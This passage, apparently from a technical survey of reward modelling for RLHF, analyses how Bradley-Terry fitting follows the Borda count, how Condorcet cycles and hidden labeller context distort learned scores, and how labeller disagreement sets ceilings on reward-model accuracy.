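The error is the average log ratio of true to predicted probabilities, capped at B so that a prediction near zero cannot make it infinite. L is the network's depth, d is the embedding's dimension, β measures how smooth the true preference probabilities are, and α is another regularity constant. The theorem also requires training to get close to the lowest possible loss.

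The bound is reassuring in principle but far too loose to estimate how much data a real model needs. If we set α = 1 and β = 2 and ignore the logarithms, halving the bound takes about 11 times as many labels with a 10-dimensional embedding. With 4,096 dimensions, a typical size for a language model, it takes 2^1025 times as many. Reward models do learn from realistic amounts of data, so the preferences they learn must have a much simpler structure than the theorem assumes.

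Accurate probabilities also don't guarantee accurate score gaps. A given error in the preference probability p produces an error in the gap proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 for an evenly matched pair and 101 when p is 99%. Comparisons between responses of similar quality therefore give the most accurate estimates of the gaps.

The best response is easier to pick when it is clearly better than the others. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, bound the regret, which is the true reward lost by choosing the response with the highest learned score. Without assuming clear preferences, their bound is proportional to the cube root of the squared error in the scores. If the best response nearly always has a preference probability well above 50%, the bound approaches the squared error itself. For a squared error of 0.001, the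 bound would fall from 0.1 towards 0.001, up to constants.

### When the order is enough

Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores. If the learned score is any increasing function of the true reward, the best response still gets the highest score. Sun and colleagues therefore argue that a reward model needs only order consistency with the true reward, meaning that it puts any two responses in the same order as their true rewards, and doesn't have to get the probabilities right.

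This argument is weaker for reinforcement learning, which averages the reward over everything the language model writes. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 0, 2 and 3. Always writing the middle one earns 2, while alternating between the other two earns 1.5 on average. Cubing the rewards keeps their order, but alternating then earns 13.5 on average, while always writing the middle one earns 8.

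Nobody can observe the true rewards, so Sun and colleagues use the scores' expected agreement with the labels, or expected pairwise accuracy, as a substitute. They assume that labellers choose the response with the higher true reward more than half the time, and more often as the difference in reward grows. Under this assumption, ranking responses by true reward gives the best prediction of every label, so no other order has a higher expected accuracy.

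Their theorem also covers models that fall short of this ideal, using two error parameters, ε (below 0.15) and δ (below 1). If a model agrees with at least 1 − δε of the labels, it agrees with the true order on at least 1 − 4ε − δ − κ of the pairs, where κ is the share of pairs on which labellers are not reliable enough. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the model must match 99.5% of the labels, labellers must be right at least 97% of the time to count as reliable, and the model is guaranteed to agree with the true order on at least 70% of pairs, minus κ. For any allowed values of ε and δ, the model must match more than 85% of the labels. The best reward model that Frick and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena votes matched 66.6%, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. For ordinary preference data, the case for order consistency depends on the assumption about labellers, which can fail.

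### A majority favourite that comes second

Suppose 55% of labellers rank three responses A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to both B and C. If developers collect unlimited labels, sample all three pairs equally and let each response take any score, the loss is lowest when B scores 0.53, A scores 0 and C scores −0.99.

| Pair | Share of labellers who prefer the first | Fitted probability |
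|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 37% |
| A over C | 55% | 73% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The fitted scores give the order B, A, C. This order matches 45% of the labels on A and B, 55% on A and C, and 100% on B and C, for an expected accuracy of 66.7%. The order A, B, C would reach 70%. More data wouldn't help, because these scores already minimise the loss on the whole population. Their mean loss is 0.571, while any scores that put A level with or above B have a mean loss of at least 0.586.

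Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof of why this happens. At the minimum, the upward and downward pulls on each score cancel out, which means that each response's average predicted win rate equals its actual average win rate. In the example, B's predictions average (63% + 82%)/2 = 72.5%, and labellers do choose B in 72.5% of its comparisons. The corresponding figures are 55% for A and 22.5% for C. Against a fixed set of opponents, a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate. The fitted scores must therefore follow the order of the actual win rates:

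$$\text{Borda}(y) = \text{average over sampled responses } z \text{ of } P(y \text{ preferred to } z)$$

This average is the Borda count, with a response sampled against itself counting as half a win. Zermelo had already equated predicted and actual win rates in his work on tournaments, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) applied the result to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with three colours in which three of five people like blue best, but red wins the Borda count by 7 to 6.

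*Differential Voting* (2026) points out that, for a single fixed pair, minimising the logistic loss always gives the higher score to the response that most labellers prefer. When the same score has to fit several comparisons, the result can go against the majority. B loses narrowly to A but beats C every time, and fitting that large win requires raising B's score or lowering C's. Lowering C's score makes the prediction for A and C worse, so the fit partly lowers C and partly raises B, and B ends up above A.

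If the better of two responses also does at least as well as the other against every rival, the fitted order is right even when the Bradley-Terry formula is wrong. Sun and colleagues' assumption about labellers implies this condition, because a better response has a larger gap over any worse rival and a smaller deficit against any better one. The example doesn't meet the condition, because A beats B but does worse than B against C.

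Their alternative to the Bradley-Terry loss has the same problem. They train an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won its comparison, without showing it the other response, and use the log-odds as the score. The classifier estimates the average win rate directly, so with equal sampling it also puts B first. They compared the two methods in more than 12,000 training runs.

### Which responses the labellers see

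Because the Borda count averages over sampled responses, the order of A and B depends on how often C appears. A ranks above B when the language model that supplies the responses writes C less than 10% of the time, but the order reverses if it writes C more often, even if the labellers' preferences stay the same.

Near-copies can have the same effect. Halpern and colleagues note that a language model often writes one answer in many wordings, and each wording counts as another response. Suppose C is 5% of the samples, and developers switch to a model that produces many paraphrases of C, so that together they make up 20%. B's learned score then rises above A's, although the paraphrases contain no new information about A or B.

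The exact Borda result also holds only if developers draw both responses in a pair independently from the same source. If they instead mostly compare strong responses with each other, for example, each response's predicted win rate still matches its actual one. But responses then face different opponents, so a higher win rate no longer implies a higher score.

Developers who use this loss function are choosing to put B first, whether or not they notice. That isn't obviously a mistake, since everyone ranks B first or second, while 45% of labellers rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable responses over polarising ones, and the usual complaint is that this rewards blandness. B may well be the better choice for medical advice to the general public, but it is the wrong one if the developers have promised to follow the majority.

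*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that the Borda count does at least respect unanimity, meaning that if all labellers prefer one response to another, it ranks the preferred response higher. That guarantee assumes that scores can vary freely. If each score is a weighted sum of fixed features, the scores may be unable to match the Borda order.

### What comparisons leave out

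Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a labeller's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input. It includes who the labeller is, which instructions they followed and random inconsistency.

Their main example is a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 point of value from seeing the information and 20% gain 10, showing it adds an average of 1.2 points per user. But 80% of users choose the response without it, so the reward model learns to score that response higher.

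The same thing can happen even when the majority is right about every pair. In the example with A, B and C, suppose the 55% group values A at 10, B at 1 and C at 0, while the 45% group values A at 0, B at 2 and C at 1. The average values are 5.5 for A, 1.45 for B and 0.45 for C, which agree with all three majorities, but B still gets the highest learned score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist.

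They also prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone. Suppose instead that the 55% group values A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0, and the 45% group values them at 0, 10 and 9. Every labeller makes the same choices as before, but the averages are now 5.05 for B, 4.05 for C and 1.1 for A. The two populations produce identical datasets, so any method gets the order wrong for at least one of them.

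*AnyRank* (2026), a paper on ranking robot policies, gives a similar example without any labellers. One policy scores 1 in 70% of trials and 0 in the rest, and another always scores 0.85. The first wins 70% of the comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry ranking puts it first, although its average score is lower, at 0.7. More data increases the statistical confidence in that order.

The Borda count replaces the value a labeller places on a response with the response's percentile in that labeller's ranking of all the responses. This limits the influence of strong feelings, which hurts the low-income students but also stops a few people with extreme views from deciding the outcome. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the fitted scores follow the order of average values if the disagreement is random noise with the same distribution for every response. The two orders can differ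 when disagreement is larger for some responses than for others, or when it always runs in the same direction for one group.

The Borda count also gives labellers a reason to lie. If enough of A's supporters (more than 35% of all labellers) choose C over B whenever they see that pair, B's average win rate falls below A's and A comes first. Paid labellers have little to gain from this, but people who vote on responses from a product they use might benefit.

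### Majorities that go in circles

In the A, B, C example, some set of scores agrees with every majority, but minimizing the loss doesn't produce them. Sometimes no such scores exist. Suppose a third of labellers rank three responses in the order A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Each labeller's ranking is consistent, but the majorities form what social choice theorists call a Condorcet cycle.

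No score can match the majority on every pair, because it would have to put A above B, B above C and C above A. All three responses win half their comparisons, so the cross-entropy fit gives them equal scores and a loss of 0.693. A model that predicted each pair separately could reach a loss of 0.637. The best strict orders of the three responses, such as A, B, C, have an expected accuracy of 55.6%, compared with 66.7% for following the majority on each pair.

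Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, without ties, some set of scores agrees with every majority exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle. Checking every group of three responses is enough, because any longer cycle contains a cycle of three. When they drew the shares of the six possible rankings of three responses at random, about 6% of the draws produced a cycle.

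They also show that, for any fixed panel of three or more labellers, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. This is a smaller problem for reward models than it sounds. In their main model, each labeller draws a ranking at random using the Plackett-Luce formula, with limits on how much better one response can be than another. The preference probabilities in the whole population then follow the Bradley-Terry model, so one score per response represents them exactly. The cycles appear because a small panel is a noisy sample of that population. The theorem also guarantees only that at least one cycle exists, so with 100 responses, the scores may have to contradict the panel's majority on just one of the 4,950 pairs.

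Cycles in the population's preferences would be a more serious problem, and the theorem doesn't establish how common they are when real people compare texts.

### Richer representations expose more disagreement

A reward model can't give different scores to two responses that look the same to it. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study how the level of detail in the embedding affects the fit. They compare the model's loss with the lowest loss possible for anyone who knew all the preference probabilities, and split the difference exactly into two parts:

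$$\text{excess loss} = \text{embedding loss} + \text{agreement cost}$$

The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as identical. Agreement is lost when the model can distinguish the responses but no single score can fit the preferences between them.

If the embedding can't distinguish A from C in the cycle above, the labels for "A or C" against B average 50%, and so do the labels for A against C. Equal scores fit these averages perfectly, so the agreement cost is zero and the whole excess loss of 0.057 per pair is embedding loss. A more detailed embedding that separates A from C reduces the embedding loss to zero. But the averages then show the cycle, which no set of scores can fit, so the agreement cost rises to 0.057.

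Dong and colleagues prove that, if each embedding keeps all the distinctions made by the one before it, lower bounds on the two parts move in opposite directions as detail increases. They found the same pattern in synthetic data and real data, including joke ratings and sushi rankings. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

That last finding should be read cautiously, because a model with a more detailed embedding can always reproduce the simpler model's scores by not using the extra detail. Its lowest possible total on the same data therefore cannot be higher than the simpler model's. In the cycle example, the extra detail does not change the total. If the measured total rises, the fitting procedure probably didn't find the best scores. It is safer to conclude that a better underlying language model can remove the embedding loss but not the agreement cost.

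They also consider repeated training, in which each round shifts the responses towards those with high scores and then refits the embedding and the reward together. Neither source of error necessarily shrinks from one round to the next. The process can converge only when all the remaining responses have the same score, and the reward model then no longer ranks them.

### The case for keeping one score

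Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) try to explain, in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, why RLHF works well in practice despite these results. Most pairs get only one label, so the recorded preference for such a pair is 100% to 0%. They prove that, with these labels, the fit gives the highest score to the Condorcet winner, the response that beats every other response by majority, if there is one. If developers have several labels per pair, they can get the same result by replacing them with the majority's choice before training. The fit then orders responses by the number of rivals they beat, known as the Copeland rule. In the A, B, C example, A beats two rivals, B beats one and C beats none, so the order is A, B, C.

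The argument for majority labels is sound, but the argument for single labels proves less than it seems to. With one label per pair, the winner in the dataset needn't be the winner among labellers. If a different random labeller judges each of the three pairs, B wins both its comparisons in 45% of datasets, A wins both in 30%, and the remaining 25% contain a cycle. If a network can't distinguish between many similar prompts, it averages their labels, which gives the Borda order again.

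A better defence is that the voting rules only disagree when labellers are fairly divided. With n equally sampled responses, a response must have the highest average win rate if more than (n − 1)/n of labellers prefer it to each rival. That threshold is 67% for three responses and 89% for nine. It covers the worst case, in which every labeller prefers one rival to all the remaining responses, so smaller majorities will often be enough. A single score therefore loses little where most labellers agree, as they may on whether an answer follows the instructions, but it may hide real conflict on political or personal questions.

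Guarantees also exist for scores that don't fit perfectly. *Mind the Gap* gives them for cases where the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, by adding terms for the error that even the best available scoring function would make. Such guarantees show that training gets close to the best score as measured by the chosen loss, but in the A, B, C example that score still puts B first.

### Distributions and pairwise models

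A reward model can instead predict a distribution of scores for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues call their version distributional preference learning. One variant predicts the mean and variance of each response's score, and another predicts a probability for each of several score levels. The chance that one response beats another is the chance that a score drawn at random from its distribution is higher than one drawn from the other's.

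The second variant can represent the A, B, C example exactly. B scores 3, C scores 2, and A scores 4 with probability 55% and 1 with probability 45%. This reproduces all three preference probabilities, and A's wide spread shows that labellers disagree about it. But someone still has to decide how to choose between A and B, because A has the higher median (4 against 3) and B has the higher mean (3 against 2.65). The labels also don't fix the distance between levels, so changing A's top score from 4 to 10 would fit them just as well and give A the higher mean.

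Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on the data from Bai and colleagues, in which some labels reward helpfulness and others harmlessness. The model's input didn't include which kind each label was. To measure hidden context, they estimated how much of the variation in scores the responses explained. For the mean-and-variance variant, the share was 89% with only the helpfulness labels, 77% with only the harmlessness labels and 53% with both, so the method detected the conflict between the two kinds of label.

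They then gave the models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on both kinds of label scored the harmful response higher in 25.1% of cases. The variant with score levels did so in 32.1% of cases when they used its average score, but in only 13.4% when they judged each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution. With that second rule, its accuracy on the helpfulness labels was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. Most of the benefit came from this cautious rule, which can't be applied to a model that gives only a single score.

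*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses a similar method that predicts a probability for each rating on a fixed scale, and shows that the Bradley-Terry model is a special case of the general approach. Its best model averaged 74.2% over four benchmarks, against 68.6% for a Bradley-Terry model from DeepSeek. But on the human votes collected by Frick and colleagues, the DeepSeek model was more accurate, at 68.3% against 65.3% for the best of the new models. The models started from different language models, so the results don't isolate the effect of predicting a distribution.

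A more radical alternative is to drop separate scores and use a general preference model, which reads two responses together and predicts the preference probability directly. It can therefore represent any set of preferences, including cycles. In Nash learning from human feedback, a method from Google DeepMind, two language models play a game in which each tries to write the response that the preference model favours. Liu and colleagues prove that, leaving out ties and the penalty for drifting from the original model, the solution when there is a Condorcet winner is to write that response every time. Otherwise, the solution is a mix of several responses. For the cycle of three, the models write each response a third of the time.

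This mixing, which Liu and colleagues see as a way to preserve minority preferences, does so only when no response beats all the others. In the A, B, C example, Nash learning would always produce A, which 45% of labellers rank last, while the ordinary reward model scores B highest, which no labeller ranks last. Pairwise models also need more computation to use. Choosing the best of 16 responses takes 16 runs of a reward model, but comparing every pair takes 120 runs of a preference model.

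## How disagreement among labellers limits accuracy

Even a reward model that predicted the exact preference probability for every pair would get some labels wrong, because labellers disagree and the model isn't given the identity of the labeller who will judge the pair. If 80% of labellers prefer the first response, the model's best option is to score that response higher, which will be wrong for one label in five on average. The accuracy ceiling, the highest expected pairwise accuracy any model can reach on a given kind of label, is 80% for this pair.

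Some systems have scored above the level of agreement between labellers. Researchers have nevertheless often treated that level as a ceiling, presuming that a model can't agree with people more than they agree with each other. Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, collected six statements of this view from papers on language processing, including one that agreement between people "defines the upper limit on our ability to measure automated performance". None of the papers cited a source, and a professional literature search service couldn't find one. It did find six papers describing 20 systems that had exceeded labeller agreement, with a median score of 0.836 against a median agreement of 0.75. *Consistency is Key* (2023) notes that agreement is still frequently used as an upper bound.

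The 20 systems show that the claim does not always hold. They can't be used to estimate how often it fails, because Boguslav and Cohen were looking for exceptions. Many of the original comparisons are also between a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, and an F1 score, which combines two kinds of error rate without that correction. The two measures are about the same when chance agreement is close to zero. With two responses to choose from, chance agreement is about 50%, so a kappa of 0.45 and an accuracy of 70% can't be compared directly.

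### Why a model can beat the agreement rate

Take the pair that 80% of labellers decide in favour of the first response. Two labellers judging separately both choose the first response 64% of the time and both choose the second 4% of the time, so they agree 68% of the time. A model that always picks the first response agrees with a labeller 80% of the time. For a preference probability p,

$$\text{agreement} = p^2+(1-p)^2, \qquad \text{ceiling} = \max(p,\,1-p)$$

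If m is the larger of p and 1 − p, the ceiling exceeds the agreement rate by (1 − m)(2m − 1). The difference is zero when labellers are unanimous or evenly split, and reaches its maximum of 12.5 percentage points when they divide 75 to 25. A model can exceed the agreement rate because it can side with the majority every time, while a labeller sometimes holds the minority view. A model that imitated one randomly chosen labeller on each pair would only match the agreement rate.

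This result is older than the debate about it. Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest neighbor pattern classification*, studied a rule that gives each new case the label of the most similar case on record. With enough records, the most similar case is almost identical to the new one, so copying its label is like asking a second labeller. The rule's error rate D is then the rate at which two labellers disagree. If R* is the lowest error rate that any method can achieve, then for two classes

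$$R^* \le D \le 2R^*(1-R^*)$$

Cover and Hart showed that these bounds are the tightest possible. Their proof needed some conditions on the data, which Devroye (1981) removed in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*.

### From an agreement rate to a ceiling

Most studies report one agreement rate for a whole dataset, and the same inequality converts that rate into a range for the ceiling. If a is the agreement rate on a single pair, then a = p² + (1 − p)² = ½[1 + (2p − 1)²], so the ceiling for that pair is ½[1 + √(2a − 1)].

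Now average over all pairs, and call the average agreement rate A. Each pair's ceiling is at least as high as its agreement rate, so the overall ceiling is at least A. The square root curve flattens as a rises, so a mixture of easy and hard pairs has a lower average ceiling than a dataset in which every pair has the agreement rate A. Therefore

$$A \;\le\; \text{accuracy ceiling} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

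Ouyang and colleagues reported that the labellers behind InstructGPT's training data agreed 72.6% of the time, which puts the ceiling on a model's accuracy between 72.6% and 83.6%. At 60% agreement, the ceiling is between 60% and 72.4%, and at 90% it is between 90% and 94.7%. Low agreement therefore does prevent a model from scoring very high, which may be why the belief in a strict limit has lasted.

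The derivation assumes that labels for a given pair of responses are independent, that labellers can't declare a tie, and that the model isn't given the labeller's identity. If any of these assumptions is false, the range can be wrong.

The rate at which labellers agree can be far above the highest accuracy a reward model can reach, because their choices may depend on something that isn't in the model's input. Suppose two labellers see each pair in the same order and always choose the left-hand response, so they agree 100% of the time. If the sides are random and the model's input doesn't include them, the model can't predict the labellers' choices with more than 50% accuracy.

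Information about who the labeller is can raise the maximum accuracy of a reward model. If 75% of labellers always prefer the shorter response and 25% always prefer the longer one, a model given only the text can be at most 75% accurate. A model that is also given each labeller's preference can reach 100%.

When labellers can declare a tie, agreement is the sum of three squared probabilities instead of two. Researchers who drop the ties can use the two-way formula on the remaining pairs, but the result applies only to those pairs, which are probably easier than the rest.

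### Simulated labellers

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulated labellers to test whether agreement between labellers limits how well a model can perform. The labellers sorted cases into two classes, and their probability of choosing the positive class was a logistic function of one random variable. Two labellers each labelled half of the 1,000 training cases, and both labelled the same 100 test cases. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to the training labels and repeated the whole process 100 times. The model's average F1 score against a labeller was 0.67, compared with 0.58 between the two labellers, and its kappa was 0.35, compared with 0.16.

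These results fit the formula. With balanced classes, a kappa of 0.16 means an agreement rate of 58%, which puts the ceiling between 58% and 70%. The model's kappa of 0.35 corresponds to an accuracy of about 67.5%. Because the two simulated labellers followed the same rule, they could also represent one person labelling the same cases twice. A labeller's rate of agreement with themselves is therefore not a ceiling on the model's accuracy either.

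In a second experiment, Richie and colleagues varied how much the labellers' thresholds differed, how random their choices were, whether the model's own predictions were random, and how much the labellers relied on a second variable that the model didn't have. The model agreed with the labellers more than they agreed with each other in 46 of the 54 combinations. Differences between the labellers' thresholds helped the model, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each labeller than they were to each other. In all eight combinations where the model's agreement was lower, it lacked the second variable, and in seven of those its predictions were also random.

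Reward models often lack information that labellers use. For example, a labeller may know that a quoted statistic is wrong when the model cannot detect the error. A reward model whose accuracy is below the rate at which labellers agree has therefore not reached the limit set by the labels, and could probably still learn more.

### Same agreement, different ceilings

The agreement rate can be the same whether labellers are slightly divided on every pair or evenly divided on only some of them. For example, two datasets could both have 74.5% agreement. In the first, 85% of labellers favour the same response in each pair. In the second, labellers are unanimous on 49% of the pairs and evenly split on the other 51%.

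| | Every pair splits 85 to 15 | 49% unanimous, 51% coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| Ceiling when one labeller sets the test label | 85% | 74.5% |
| Ceiling when the majority of five sets it | 97.3% | 74.5% |
| Lowest possible cross-entropy loss | 0.423 | 0.354 |
| Three labellers all agree | 61.75% | 61.75% |
| Four labellers split two to two | 9.8% | 19.1% |

A model with 80% accuracy on single labels from the first dataset can still improve. On a large test set from the second dataset, 80% should be impossible, so that score would suggest that test labels had leaked into training.

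The dataset with the higher accuracy ceiling also has the higher minimum loss, measured here in nats (the unit that comes with natural logarithms). On the first dataset, the best model gives the majority's choice a probability of 85% on every pair. Its loss is 0.163 when the labeller sides with the majority and 1.897 otherwise, for an average of 0.423. On the second, the best model's loss is close to zero on the unanimous pairs and 0.693 on the coin flips, for an average of 0.354. These datasets are the two extremes for a fixed agreement rate. The ceiling and the minimum loss are both highest when every pair is equally hard, as in the first, and both lowest when every pair is either unanimous or a coin flip, as in the second. Between the extremes, a dataset with a higher ceiling can have a lower minimum loss. Comparing losses across datasets can therefore easily mislead.

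Using a majority vote as the test label raises the maximum accuracy a reward model can reach only if labellers tend to prefer the same response. If 85% of labellers prefer one response, a majority of five will nearly always choose it. If labellers are evenly split, the majority vote is as random as a single vote.

The same is true of other kinds of human judgment. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) shows that two markers generally agree with each other less than a model could agree with their average mark, and predicts that the gap will widen as marking gets noisier. When agreement is measured by correlation, a model's ceiling is the square root of the reliability of the human ratings. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated how safe streets looked in photographs. A single rating had a reliability of 0.138,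 so no model could correlate with it above 0.37. Averaging about 7.4 ratings per image raised the ceiling to 0.737.

### How many labels per pair an estimate needs

Collecting two labels per pair gives an agreement rate, which narrows the maximum possible accuracy to a range but doesn't determine where in that range it falls. A third label doesn't help when there are only two options. If p is the probability that a labeller prefers the first response, the chance that three labellers all agree is 1 − 3p(1 − p) and the agreement rate is 1 − 2p(1 − p), so each can be calculated from the other. Telling the two datasets in the table apart takes at least four labels per pair, at which point the second produces about twice as many two-to-two splits.

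*TripScore* (2025), which trains a reward for travel plans, estimated how often its labellers were right by assuming that they are equally reliable on every case and that their errors fall evenly on the two wrong labels. Pairs of labellers agreed on 71.7% of cases. Under the assumption, each labeller would match the underlying truth 83.9% of the time, and the model's 60.3% agreement with labellers would mean 68.9% agreement with the truth. Three labellers would also all agree about 59% of the time, as they did. But a different assumption fits both agreement rates almost as well. If 48% of the cases were certain, 39% were toss-ups between two labels and 13% were toss-ups between all three, the highest agreement with labellers that any model could reach would be about 72% instead of 84%.

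If the true preference probabilities were known, the ceiling on accuracy would be easy to estimate. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) averages the smaller of p and 1 − p over all cases, where p is the true probability, to get an unbiased estimate of the lowest possible error. In practice, researchers replace p with the share of votes. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) prove in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* that the resulting ceiling is never too low on average and usually too high. For example, if labellers choose by coin flip, the true ceiling is 50%, but three votes always produce a majority, and its average share is 75%. With five votes the average is still 69%, and with 50 it is 56%. The excess shrinks in proportion to the number of votes when labellers clearly lean one way, but only in proportion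 to its square root when they are evenly split.

The highest accuracy that labeller disagreement allows can't be reliably estimated from a reward model's own probabilities, even if the model is perfectly calibrated. A calibrated model's average confidence in the response it favours equals its own accuracy, which may be well below that ceiling. For example, if a calibrated model predicts 50% for every pair, the estimated ceiling would be 50% on any dataset.

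When labels are scarce, the conclusion can depend on the method used to estimate the lowest possible error. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, studied a collection of texts that had an average of 3.4 labels each. For predicting one labeller's choice among seven emotion classes, one method put the lowest possible error at 25.8% and another put it at 39.1%. Depending on the method and on how finely the labels divided the emotions, between 38% and 103% of a single classifier's errors appeared to be unavoidable. A figure of 103% would mean that the classifier made fewer errors than the estimated minimum. Given these differences, Inoshita claimed only that at least about a third of the errors were unavoidable.

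### The TASTE dataset

*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) gives ceilings on accuracy for a dataset of preferences about graphic design. Two panels of five professional designers compared images that four AI models had made from the same prompt. The dataset covers nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony, with 80 prompts for each. All five designers on a panel agreed on 17.3% of the image pairs, 36.1% split four to one, and 46.6% split three to two.

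The paper gives two ceilings on accuracy in predicting a panel's majority vote. The first is 74.1%, which the paper describes as a single designer's accuracy against the majority of the other four. The second is 76.7%, the accuracy of a hypothetical predictor that is always right except on three-to-two splits, where it guesses (17.3% + 36.1% + half of 46.6%).

The 74.1% doesn't match its description, because the formula divides the larger number of votes by five and so counts each designer's own vote as part of the majority they are supposed to predict. Random votes would score 69% on this formula instead of 50%. If we leave out the designer's own vote and count ties among the other four as half right, a single designer matches the majority only 60% of the time.

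The vote shares imply that two designers agree on 57.6% of pairs. Based on that agreement rate alone, the highest accuracy a model could reach in predicting a new designer's choice is between 57.6% and 69.5%. The full set of vote shares, with five votes per pair, narrows this range to 63.3–68.5%, if new designers resemble the ones on the panels.

The same method gives a range of 70% to 81% for an ideal model that predicts the majority vote of a panel of five. The 76.7% figure is within this range but is not a true upper limit. An ideal model could do better than chance on three-to-two splits, because even a narrow majority usually matches what most designers would choose. It would also mispredict some of the clearer votes, when the panel disagreed with the wider population.

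These corrections make a trained model look better. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues trained a small network on the designers' choices, and it matched the majority on 61.1% of held-out pairs. They concluded that it was 13 percentage points less accurate than a single designer. By the calculation above, a sixth designer would match the majority of five on about 61% to 62% of pairs, so the model was about as accurate as a designer from outside the panel.

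The network was right on 65.3% of the pairs where the labellers were unanimous, where an ideal model would be right nearly every time, and on about 60% of the others. It compared the two images directly, while the best version that scored each image separately, as a reward model does, reached 58.3% accuracy. Nine existing systems trained on other data reached between 49.9% and 54.3%.

Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues also argue that the designers share a weak common taste rather than splitting into rival camps, because majority votes formed a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) for at most 15% of prompts on any criterion, compared with 21% for random votes. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because if one camp ranks three responses A, B, C and the other ranks them B, C, A, the larger camp wins every vote and no cycle forms.

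### Random mistakes leave the majority in place

A model can learn the right order even when labelling errors limit its measured accuracy. Suppose all labellers prefer response A to response B but click the wrong button 30% of the time. No model can predict more than 70% of the labels. A model that scores A higher reaches that limit, and it matches the labellers' true preference every time.

More generally, if each choice flips at random with probability ε, the recorded preference probability is

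$$p' = \tfrac12 + (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

If fewer than half of labellers' choices flip (ε < 50%), most labels still favour the response that most labellers prefer. For example, if 90% of labellers prefer A and 20% of their choices flip, 74% of the labels favour A. The score gap that best fits the labels falls from 2.20 to 1.05, but A still scores higher. This is one reason Sun and colleagues aim to rank responses correctly rather than to predict accurate probabilities.

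Flipped labels increase the number of labels needed to identify the majority preference. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that n labels produce the wrong majority to e^(−2n(p′ − ½)²), where p′ is the probability that a label agrees with the true majority after flips. To be 99% sure of the majority on the example pair, 15 labels are enough without flips, 40 at a 20% flip rate, and 360 at a 40% flip rate. The number of labels needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the flip rate.

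Reward models combine evidence from different pairs, so they don't need many labels on each one. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) calculates the benefit for K responses, assuming that every pair has the same number of labels and that preferences follow a single score. Its bound on the largest error is about √K times as large for a model that learns each pair separately as for a reward model, or about four times as large with 16 responses.

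Flipping labels at the same rate for every pair also preserves the order of three or more responses. It moves every response's average win rate towards 50% by the same proportion, and if all pairs are sampled equally, the fitted scores rank responses by win rate. Flips can change the order if their rate varies between pairs. Suppose all labellers prefer A to B and B to C, but A is hard to read, so they misjudge 40% of its comparisons and none of those between B and C. A then wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 70%, so B gets the highest fitted score, even though most labels for each pair are correct.

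### Shared bias does not average out

Collecting more labels reduces the effect of random mistakes but not of a bias that labellers share. Imagine two datasets in which each pair contains one correct answer and one confident but wrong answer. In the first, labellers pick the wrong answer 30% of the time through carelessness. In the second, they pick the wrong answer 70% of the time because they find it more persuasive. Both datasets have an agreement rate of 58% and an accuracy ceiling of 70%.

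The majority of 101 labellers is almost certain to be right in the first dataset and wrong in the second. A reward model that always prefers the wrong answer scores 70% on the second dataset, the maximum possible, and one that always prefers the correct answer scores 30%. Neither the agreement rate nor the held-out accuracy reveals the problem, because both depend only on the labellers' choices.

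Labellers can be biased towards answers that agree with the user, but *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that this bias does not always give those answers a higher average learned score. Labellers may nearly always choose an agreeing answer over a disagreeing one even when agreeing answers score lower on average. Suppose all disagreeing answers score 0, 95% of agreeing answers score 3, and the remaining 5% score −100. The agreeing answer wins about 90% of comparisons, but the average score of agreeing answers is −2.15. How often labellers favour a trait is therefore not enough to predict whether answers with that trait have a higher average reward.

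Collecting many labels may also not remove a systematic difference between two groups of labels. The image dataset CIFAR-10H has about 50 labels for each of 10,000 images. For a version with two classes, Ushio and colleagues calculate that using vote shares in place of true probabilities changes the estimated minimum error by less than 0.3 percentage points. Yet that estimated minimum was higher than the actual error of an existing image classifier, which should be impossible. The CIFAR-10H labellers had a harder task because they saw shrunken images, whereas the original dataset's labels came largely from the full-size versions.

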